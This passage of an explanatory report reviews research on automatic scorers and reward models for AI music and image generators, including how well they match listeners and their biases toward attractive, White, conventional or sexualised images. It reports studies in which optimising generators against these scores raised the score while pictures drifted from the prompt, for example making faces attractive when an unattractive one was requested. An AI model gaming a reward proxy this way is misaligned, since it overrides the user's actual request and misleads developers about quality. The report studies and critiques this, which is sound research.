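Only aespa's seven-day correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With 19 videos, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.85.

Early views also reflect a group's fame at the time, its promotion and the appeal of the song, whose audio the video models did not receive. Comparing videos within a group removes the differences in fame between groups, but a group's following can grow from one release to the next. Budget is another likely common cause, because a company that expects a hit can spend more on both the video and its promotion, making the video look better and get more views. The models might then be detecting the budget, and the correlation would not show that they share viewers' taste.

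### How well automatic scores match listeners

Models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, because models trained on similar data can share the same errors. Even a panel with a W close to 1 could produce a ranking that few listeners would accept. The most useful comparisons between models and listeners use AI-generated music.

Automatic scores rank whole music generators fairly well. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) reports 15,600 comparisons of ten-second clips by more than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34. In half the comparisons, listeners chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half, the clip that better matched a description. The best automatic measure of preference was a version of Fréchet audio distance, which compares the statistics of a generator's clips with those of a reference collection.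 Its ranking of the 12 generators had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the listeners' ranking, calculated from the published scores.

A smaller comparison was less conclusive. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) proposes a measure that had a rank correlation of 0.62 with listeners' rankings. The paper calls this significant, although the p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the other measures it tested had a significant correlation.

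Judging individual clips is harder, because a good generator can produce a dull clip. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 17,500 human-rated pairs, 71% of them from Grötschla and colleagues' survey. It agreed with people on 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs. Agreement was 67% for pairs from the survey but 91% for pairs of songs chosen because their expert ratings clearly differed. A single agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the pairs were.

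In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators judge 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. They used 500 of these pairs as a test called CMI-Pref and trained their own reward model partly on the others. The table shows pairwise agreement with the annotators on musical quality in CMI-Pref, and with 1,340 votes from Music Arena, a website where visitors compare generated clips.

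| Scorer | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|
| CMI-RewardBench's reward model | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| SongEval's scorer, trained on expert ratings | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| TuneJury | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4% | 59.6% |

When three people judged the CMI-Pref test pairs again, they agreed with the original choices 75.2% of the time. The reward model may have done better because, like InstructGPT's reward model, it had learned its own raters' habits. On 30 of the Music Arena pairs, two members of Kim's team agreed with the visitors' votes on 19 and 21 pairs, and with each other on 26. Thirty pairs are too few to establish an upper limit on accuracy, but specialised scorers appear to predict a stranger's vote about as well as another listener would.

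General models usually did worse, though ones newer than those in the table might do better. Two of the six audio configurations in the K-pop study used Qwen3-Omni, which scored only about ten points above chance.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared Qwen3-Omni's scores with those of 14 music experts on 2,748 clips from 31 generators. The correlation was 0.31, the highest of the five models they tested, while a single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other experts. Much of that difference arises because the experts more reliably recognise which generators are better. Among clips from the same generator, Qwen3-Omni's correlation was 0.30 and the single expert's was 0.25.

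Even this may not mean that the model rates musical quality as experts do. Its quality scores matched the experts' ratings of how well a clip fit its text prompt more closely than their ratings of musical quality. On a sample of 300 clips, the correlation fell from 0.24 with a plain request to 0.12 when the model was told to act as an expert music critic. The K-pop instructions also gave the model a critic's role, though they differed in many other ways.

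The model did much better on complete AI-generated songs. Its scores for 30-second excerpts had a correlation of 0.67 with expert ratings in SongEval, a collection of 2,399 such songs. The experts' scores were more spread out there, which may make the songs easier to rank. Training on the ratings improves results further. *MuseCritic* (2026) describes a trained scorer that writes a critique of a song and then rates it. On 200 SongEval songs kept out of training, its average correlation with the experts across five aspects of quality was 0.91. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without such training, wrote coherent critiques, but its mean squared error was more than five times as large.

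### Training music generators on these scores

Training against music scorers can also cause overoptimisation. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the generator MusicGen-small on one automatic measure at a time. Each time, the chosen measure improved and at least one of two others got worse. They then had audio-language models score clips on seven aspects of quality, and trained on the combined score. With MusicGen-small, all three outside measures improved slightly.

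This approach depended heavily on the scoring model. When asked for all seven scores at once, Music Flamingo gave every aspect the same score on more than 98% of clips. When the researchers trained a second generator, ACE-Step, on those scores, Music Flamingo's ratings rose but all three outside measures fell. The best version of ACE-Step was trained on scores from Qwen3-Omni, with a separate request for each aspect. Seven listeners preferred it to the untrained version in 36 of 52 judgments, or 69%. Wang, Yang and colleagues report p = 0.008, but that test treats the judgments as independent. Their 95% interval, which allows for differences between listeners and between prompts, runs from 48% to 89%, so the preference is still uncertain.

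Kim and colleagues trained another generator on the tenth of its own clips that TuneJury scored highest. The generator's average TuneJury score rose at all three training speeds they tried, but its output also moved further from a reference collection of human-made music. The music didn't necessarily get worse, since listeners in Grötschla and colleagues' survey preferred clips from the commercial generators Suno and Udio to the human-made tracks. But TuneJury underrated human-made music in a separate test. Listeners rated real recordings above the output of all four generators, while TuneJury ranked the recordings third of the five sources. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to TuneJury's training data, in which few pairs included real music.

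## Image reward models and attractive faces

Developers use reward models for pictures much as they do for music. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that people who rank pictures of faces tend to put attractive faces first, even when asked to judge image quality. Most of the scorers they tested also favoured attractive faces. Because these scorers match a human taste, they are less reliable measures of how well a picture is made.

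### How the scorers were built

Three of the five reward models in the study start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, which developers then train further on preference data. CLIP turns a picture and a prompt into two lists of numbers and compares the lists to score how well the picture fits the prompt. The other two start from different models that handle both images and text.

| Scorer | Starting model | Raters | Comparisons | What raters judged |
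|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 4,375 volunteers | 583,747 | Which picture they personally preferred |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Trained, paid annotators | 136,892 | Match to prompt, fidelity, harmlessness |
| MPS | CLIP | 198 crowd workers, including inspectors | 918,315 | Aesthetics, detail, match to prompt, overall quality |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | Annotators | 798,090 | Aesthetic appeal, match to prompt, image quality |
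| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million | Aesthetics, match to prompt, coherence |

PickScore's raters were people who wanted to make pictures. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the better one or declared a tie. On 500 new choices, PickScore agreed with users 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues and 56.8% for random guessing, which scores above 50% because ties earn partial credit. Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman, but a lead of 2.5 points could easily be chance with 500 choices. They also point out that the friends didn't know what picture the user had in mind.

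The annotators for *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had much stricter instructions. They rated each picture before ranking the four to nine made from the same prompt. Their guide explains fidelity as being true to an object's shape; for example, Spider-Man should have only two legs. Looks still counted, because the paper's own definition of fidelity includes being "aesthetically pleasing". Faces probably mattered too, since 38% of the prompts were about people. On test prompts, the ImageReward model matched the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other (65.3%).

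For MPS, described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected separate ratings for four qualities. Their definition of aesthetics covers composition, light, colour and atmosphere, and doesn't mention the looks of the person pictured. The overall rating, however, was meant to include the annotators' "subjective preferences". HPSv2.1 is a version of the scorer from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). That scorer learned from comparisons of pictures by nine generators and some ordinary photographs.

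*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added better photographs and images from newer generators. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, after first matching the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The team trained HPSv3 only on annotated pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes many careless errors, but also the pairs that divide people by taste.

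Mannering and colleagues also tested CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor as examples of scorers not trained on human preferences. That description fits CLIP better than the predictor, which did learn from human taste, though from ratings of single pictures instead of choices between two. The organisation LAION made the predictor by training a linear model on top of CLIP, partly with 250,000 photographs from a photography website, most of which had ratings from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, concludes that it reflects "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities".

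One scorer's preferences can also shape another's training data. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor, probably LAION's, to choose the photographs for HPSv3, keeping the top-scoring tenth in each category.

### How people ranked the faces

The 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. In each set, two faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two came from a generator trained on that collection. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". All of them then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

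For the main test, Mannering and colleagues left out the generated faces and compared only the two photographs in each set. Neither photograph could contain a generator's mistakes, so such mistakes couldn't explain a preference between them. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both for fidelity (p = 0.0018) and for aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). These p-values indicate that the tendency is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength.

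The tendency was stronger in the aesthetic group, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056. People who spent longer on the survey seemed less influenced by attractiveness, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face higher because they had just put it first. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None were labeled "blurry" in the collection, but soft light and a flattering angle can make both a portrait and the face in it look better. A participant who ranked such a portrait first might have been judging the photography correctly.

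Participants may have favoured celebrities they recognised, but this is less likely because familiar faces did not rank significantly higher. Celebrity portraits also cover a narrow range of faces and styles, and 47 people recruited online are a small sample of the audience for generated pictures. The result needs repeating with photographs of ordinary people, matched for lighting and pose.

### Attractive faces on a leaderboard

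Public leaderboards for image generators rely on similar choices. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. The site converts these picks into Elo ratings, a system first used for chess players. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − its chance of winning), and the loser loses the same number of points. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected win. Mannering and colleagues set K to 64 and started both sides at 1500, so the first winner gained 32 points.

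The researchers used the participants' rankings to simulate a contest between a group of photographs and a group of generated faces. The first version matched the less attractive real faces against the more attractive generated ones, and the second did the opposite. They ran each version 10,000 times, with the comparisons in random order.

| | Less attractive photographs against more attractive generated faces | More attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces |
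|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of photographs | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Attractiveness of generated faces | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| Elo rating of photographs | 1438 | 1506 |
| Elo rating of generated faces | 1562 | 1494 |
| Expected result | Generated faces win 67% | Photographs win 52% |

The generated faces led by 124 points in the first contest, and the photographs led by only 12 in the second. The attractiveness gap was also larger in the first contest, at 33.8 points compared with 9.8 in the second. The generated faces were about 12 points more attractive on average, so selecting the better-looking photographs gave them a smaller advantage.

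A straight line through the two results suggests that real and generated faces of equal attractiveness would score within about 20 Elo points of each other, with the generated faces slightly ahead. Participants apparently saw little difference in quality between them. The 124-point lead therefore shows that attractiveness can decide between images of similar quality, but not that it can outweigh an obvious flaw. The wording of the instructions made little difference to the lead, which was 117 points among people judging fidelity and 131 among people judging aesthetics (win rates of 66% and 68%).

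The published standard errors of 0.6 points reflect only the random order of the comparisons and exclude the much larger uncertainty from having just 47 participants. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as an estimate of how wrong existing ones are. On a real leaderboard, many prompts involve no face, and two generators given the same prompt would probably differ by less than 34 points in attractiveness.

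### Changing one feature at a time

Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on edited versions of 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection labelled for 40 attributes such as "young", "chubby", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". They used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time, making four edits of random strength for each attribute and photograph, which produced 16,000 pictures. Every picture had the same caption, "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely each scorer's results followed the strength of the edits.

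| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Not in top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with the scores of every preference-trained model except ImageReward. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 all start from CLIP, for which attractiveness was not among the top five attributes, so they probably acquired the tendency from their preference data. ImageReward's weaker result is consistent with its raters' instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal taste. But ImageReward also differed in its starting model, its annotators and the ratings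 they gave before ranking, so the instructions may not be the reason.

The contrast with the LAION-Aesthetics predictor is also less clear than it looks in the table. Its fifth-strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.31, so its correlation with attractiveness could be as high as ImageReward's.

The "attractive" label has a built-in advantage over the other 39 because it records people's overall judgment of a face. An edit toward it probably changes several features at once, including apparent age, face shape and makeup, and any of these may also affect the score. Mannering and colleagues concede that the editing model might also produce cleaner pictures when it makes a face more attractive.

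They therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs. In two collections with human attractiveness labels, the correlation between the labels and HPSv3's scores was 0.35. Attractiveness was also the best predictor of the score in a regression on the CelebA-HQ attributes. These results rule out editing errors as the whole explanation, but a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores, and differences in lighting or pose could explain part of the correlation.

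The generic caption probably made the effect look larger. "A photo of a face" fits every picture equally well, so the scores can differ only because of the pictures' appearance. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture, the correlation generally fell, disappearing for ImageReward but remaining for the other four scorers. In a later test, the team scored 50,000 faces from five generators, using the detailed prompts that had produced them. Scores correlated with predicted attractiveness at 0.07 to 0.35 for the four most affected scorers, well below the figures for edited faces.

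### An accurate prediction and a poor measure

Mannering and colleagues illustrate the problem with two generated faces. Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022) produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2 (2026) produced an unattractive face with no obvious errors. All four scorers they tried rated the older generator's picture higher.

PickScore gave the attractive face 20.52 and the other face 20.03. Under the formula used to train it, that gap of 0.49 means that about 62% of users should choose the attractive face. This may be a good prediction, but it is misleading as evidence about which generator makes better pictures. More preference data of the same kind could make the prediction more accurate without solving this problem, because raters' choices reflect both the quality of the picture and the looks of the person in it.

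The evidence that the scorers have learned this taste accurately is indirect. Nobody asked people to choose between the edited faces, so the scorers could give attractiveness more or less weight than people do. The "attractive" labels came from different people than the scorers' raters. The agreement between the two groups suggests that they share some standard of beauty, but it doesn't show what people with other standards prefer.

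### What happens to generated faces

Training on these scores can change the faces a generator produces. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to increase its HPSv2.1 score and a generator of celebrity faces to increase its PickScore. They estimated attractiveness with a separate model trained on human ratings. This model agreed with CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. In both cases, estimated attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

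Some of that rise may come from better image quality. The training also removed visible errors, and distorted eyes are likely to make a face look less attractive. The change in age and gender is harder to explain this way.

A request for an unattractive face gives a clearer test, because a scorer that compares pictures with prompts should reward a face that fits the request. The team used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from to raise the score. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α was initially 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of raising the HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. For another generator, SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

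The score therefore went up as the pictures moved away from the prompt. The same problem affects requests for deliberately ugly or abstract art. In a smaller test with PixArt-α, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. In 61 of those 300 pictures, the face changed from male to female, and in 3 it changed from female to male.

### Correcting the scores

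One remedy is to collect different preference data. In the user study, asking raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the tendency but did not remove it. Mannering and colleagues also suggest testing time limits and separate ratings for different qualities. Separate ratings may not be enough, since MPS was trained on such ratings and still favoured attractive faces.

The team's other remedy adjusts the scores of a finished reward model:

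adjusted score = original score + b × predicted attractiveness + c

The constants b and c are chosen to keep the adjusted scores close to the originals while reducing their mutual information with attractiveness. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, and is zero when the two are independent. If a scorer favours attractive faces, b is negative and attractive faces lose points.

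The researchers set the constants using 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested them on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion v3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across the 20 combinations of scorer and generator, no adjusted correlation was above 0.11.

This shows that the adjustment removes most of the association, but not that the new scores measure quality better. If attractive faces in a set also have fewer distortions, the adjustment removes points they deserved for quality. Checking this would require people to compare faces matched for attractiveness but different in quality. The method also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which reflects its own raters' standards. It suits only prompts that don't mention attractiveness, since a person who asks for a beautiful face should be able to get one.

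### Race, gender and sexualised pictures

Features of a person other than attractiveness also affect these scores. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also used ReNO to raise scores, with three generators and a wider set of prompts. They first asked for full-body pictures of men and women in everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The average increase was 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

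They next tested whether raising the score changed a person's apparent race. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from that prompt, and then raised the score. Of the pictures that had not shown a White person, 89.2% showed one after they raised the HPS score, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that had shown a White person almost always still did.

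The generators may produce mostly White people by default, so almost any change to the carefully chosen noise might have had this effect. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, people of other races mostly kept their apparent race, which is evidence against that explanation. The measurement of race is less certain, because it used CLIP to compare each picture with portraits of people who had stated their own race. HPS was built from CLIP, so raising a picture's HPS score could change how CLIP classifies it more than how a person would see it.

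The researchers also scored sets of unaltered pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the score gap between men and women tended to follow US employment figures. Men scored higher in jobs that men mostly hold, and women in many of the jobs that women mostly hold. This pattern was weaker when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces.

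A preference for attractive faces can't explain all of this. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness of the five reward models, yet it was among the strongest in favouring White people. Raising its score also turned more than 39% of the women in the occupation pictures into men, while HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women in the face pictures. The occupation prompts may explain some of that difference, because the scores partly follow who usually does a job.

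CLIP's results suggest that some of these tendencies come from pretraining, since CLIP had no preference training and still turned more than a third of the non-White people White. Asking raters to focus on fidelity might therefore reduce the influence of attractiveness but leave much of the racial pattern in place.

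## Image reward models and deliberately unattractive art

Mannering and colleagues found that raising an image's reward model score could make a face attractive even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one. Artists ask for unattractive pictures for many reasons, including satire and protest. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models reward such pictures for matching the prompt. Results varied widely, but HPSv3 usually scored a conventional picture that ignored the prompt higher than an unattractive one that followed it.

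### Prompts for unconventional pictures

The team started with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They took their list of unpopular qualities from VisionReward, a scorer that rates features such as clarity, colour, lighting and emotion separately. Its guide for human raters describes what a bad picture looks like on each feature. For every caption, they picked two to four features at random and had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL rewrite the caption as a prompt for a picture that was bad on those features.

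Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption (the ordinary picture) and another from each rewritten caption (the unconventional picture). The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. Qwen3-VL judged which picture fit that caption better, and that picture counted as the correct choice. The team dropped ties.

Eighteen people checked a sample of 40 Qwen3-VL verdicts. The verdicts matched their average answer 92% of the time, excluding ties. The sample excluded pictures that might upset people, so it provides little evidence of how well Qwen3-VL judges unpleasant emotions.

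| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, were better than all six reward models at choosing the picture that fit the prompt. HPSv3 chose the worse match 62% of the time. The other five did better than chance, and PickScore agreed with Qwen3-VL about as often as GPT-5-Chat did. GPT-5-Chat's figure is probably a little low, because the team counted its ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

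A low score on this test can reveal a bias toward conventional pictures, but a high score can't show that a scorer has good judgment. CLIP's published statistics imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs, so a scorer that always chose it would also have done well.

The failure happens easily when one number covers both how well a picture fits its prompt and how attractive it is. Suppose a scorer adds the two. An unconventional picture that leads by two points on fit but trails by three on attractiveness loses by a point, and the total doesn't show which part decided the result.

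### What the generators produced

The researchers also measured how far each generator departed from conventional quality when asked to, by scoring both the ordinary and the unconventional picture with HPSv3 against the original caption. A much lower score for the unconventional picture suggests that the generator followed the request.

| Generator | Main aim of further training | HPSv3 score, unconventional picture | Drop from ordinary picture |
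|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | High HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| GenEval version | Following prompts | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| PickScore version | High PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |
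| SDXL | Starting model | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | Attractive pictures | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | Not disclosed | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux had the smallest drop. In about 64% of cases, its unconventional picture fit the rewritten prompt no better than its ordinary one. The version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore also made more polished pictures than its starting model, but there was no sign that it failed this comparison more often (p = 0.57). Training for attractiveness therefore weakened the requested effects in both models, but only DanceFlux clearly failed more often than its starting model.

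Flux Krea shows that training on taste does not always have this effect. Its developers trained it toward their own preferences instead of a general standard, and it had the largest drop in the Flux family. But it started from a rawer version of Flux than the others, so the choice of taste may not explain the drop.

### Faces, photographs and paintings

The rewritten prompts changed several features, so Guo and colleagues also ran a simpler test on emotion. They used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people, then to change the expression to anger, fear or sadness while keeping everything else the same. Each scorer compared the happy picture with the edited one, using a prompt that asked for the negative emotion.

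| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one about four times out of five, although the prompt described anger. DanceFlux had a similar bias when generating faces. In BLIP's ratings of how clearly each face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger. Flux Dev, the model it was trained from, scored about 0.5 for both.

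The team next used language models to search AVA, a collection of photographs from an online competition site, and found 2,928 with intentional effects such as motion blur or grain. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that asked for the effect and one that didn't, and a generator made a clean picture from the second. HPSv3 then scored both images against the caption that asked for the effect, and the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. This is a large gap, since HPSv3 scores mostly run from 0 to 15.

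Blur and grain may not explain the whole gap. Photographers posted these pictures between 2002 and 2012, and generated pictures have a polish that HPSv3 may reward whatever the subject. Guo and colleagues suspect this polish is why the gap was much larger here than in the tests where both pictures were generated. Running the same comparison on conventional AVA photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the intentional effects.

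The last check used about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a collection of rated artworks that includes abstract compositions. The paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have ranked them tenth of 12 on its August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern generators. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904), an early Fauvist painting with deliberately unnatural colours, scored 1.73 with a prompt that asked for Fauvism.

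The paintings' low scores are weaker evidence than the paired tests. The paintings weren't compared with other pictures made for the same prompts, so the scores don't show that HPSv3 scored a picture higher when it fit the prompt worse. They also don't show that HPSv3 differs from the public, since many people may dislike the same paintings. LAPIS includes ratings from about 24 people per painting, and comparing those with HPSv3's scores would help settle whether it does.

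### Average taste and the user's request

Guo and colleagues argue that marking down a picture for following its prompt puts an average taste above the user's request. The average may be a real statistic, but no user is the average person. They compare the scorer to a machine that throws out sour pineapples even when the customer has ordered a sour one. They also worry that people who keep getting prettier pictures than they asked for will conclude that their own taste is wrong and adopt the majority's. Their experiments measured only pictures and scores, so this effect on users is untested.

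The argument that models should make attractive pictures by default because most people want them is persuasive when a prompt leaves the matter open. The test prompts asked for something else, and a default normally gives way to a specific request. Nano Banana's results also suggest that a model can make attractive pictures by default and still follow requests for unattractive ones. Its ordinary pictures scored about 12.1 on HPSv3, almost the same as Flux Dev's 12.2, yet it departed much further from conventional quality on request. The experiments don't measure how many users make such requests. If very few do, a developer might reasonably decide that improving results for them isn't worthwhile.

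Developers also have reasons to avoid some negative imagery. A picture of suffering may distress people or damage a company's reputation, and some pictures are dangerous or illegal. Guo and colleagues exclude truly unsafe pictures from their argument, but point out that an anti-war picture may need to show the horror of war. Tests of finished models can't show why developers trained them that way. But caution about harmful content can't explain why HPSv3 gives lower scores to pictures with motion blur, and it is a poor reason to replace a sad face with a happy one. A separate safety filter could block harmful pictures without making every picture more cheerful.

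A third possibility is that the scorers are unreliable on unfamiliar pictures. The experiments largely rule out the simplest version, that the prompts or pictures are too strange to interpret. CLIP and BLIP usually matched the pictures to the right prompts, and most of the reward models start from one of those two. BLIP also gave the paintings an average match score of 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. Confusion should also push a scorer's accuracy toward 50%, but HPSv3 was right about angry faces only 19% of the time.

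The evidence is less complete for HPSv3 because the team did not separately test Qwen2-VL, the model it starts from. HPSv3 may also have learned from very few prompts that asked for something unattractive. In ordinary preference data, raters nearly always prefer a sharp picture to a blurred one, so a scorer could learn that blur is bad without learning that it is right when the prompt asks for it. HPSv3's preference would then come from a gap in the data, and its raters might not share it. Adding comparisons in which people judge pictures against prompts for unattractive images would test this explanation.

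### What the LAION-Aesthetics predictor favours

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores a picture without seeing the prompt, so its score can't take any request into account. LAION used the predictor to select pictures for a dataset, and Stability AI pretrained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on that dataset. The predictor therefore influenced the generator before any preference optimisation.

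*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* examines which pictures the predictor scores at 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality. About 1.2 billion pictures in LAION's dataset pass the lowest threshold of 4.5, but only about 625,000 reach 6.5. The audit also ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art.

| Works on WikiArt | Total | Scoring 6.5 or more |
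|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |
| All abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted realistic views of cities. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the WikiArt collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or higher. Realist, Romantic and Impressionist works tended to score high, while Cubist and Pop Art works tended to score low. The predictor's ranking is therefore very different from that of art historians, who consider Picasso much more important than Cortès.

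Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic departments. The audit interprets this as a preference for Western and Japanese art. As it acknowledges, the form of the works probably matters a great deal too, because many of the museum's images show objects such as pots and statues. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, even though it is central to the Western tradition.

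The predictor learned from three sets of ratings:

| Ratings | Images | Who gave them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Users of an English-language photography competition site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings in the Simulacra collection, and according to its documentation, contributors lean toward fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the version of the predictor whose results looked best to him and weighted the three collections according to his "subjective taste". The predictor therefore reflects the tastes of a few enthusiast communities and of Schuhmann himself. About 60% of the training images were photographs, which may explain the preference for realism.

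Averaging also removed information about how much voters disagreed. The AVA dataset keeps the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the AVA paper reports that the photographs that most divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only the averages, so a dataset filtered by its scores can lose pictures that many people love. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and half give it 3, it averages 6 and misses the 6.5 cutoff, while a photograph that everyone gives 7 passes.

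### One shared score or many personal ones

Defenders of a shared score can point out that people agree about much of what makes a picture good, and that it works for someone who has never rated anything. Critics reply that the remaining differences are real preferences, which pooling treats as errors. Recruiting raters with better taste would not solve this, because averaging their ratings would still discard the differences among them. Optimising a generator strongly for the shared score makes the problem worse, since the generator can almost entirely drop a style that 40% of people prefer.

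Most preference data can't show how large these differences are. Many collections have only one or two judgments per picture, too few to distinguish an unusual taste from a careless click. HPSv3 collected enough judgments to reveal disagreement, but excluded the disputed pairs from training.

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with 15 people rating each picture. Their personalised scorer uses a person's demographic details and a few of their past ratings. For a new user, it finds people in its training data who liked similar pictures and uses what it learned about them. The table shows how often each scorer ranked two pictures in the same order as an individual user did, and how often it matched the order given by the average ratings. None of the test users were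 in the personalised scorer's training data.

| Scorer | Individual users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| Personalised scorer | 66.3% | 68.0% |

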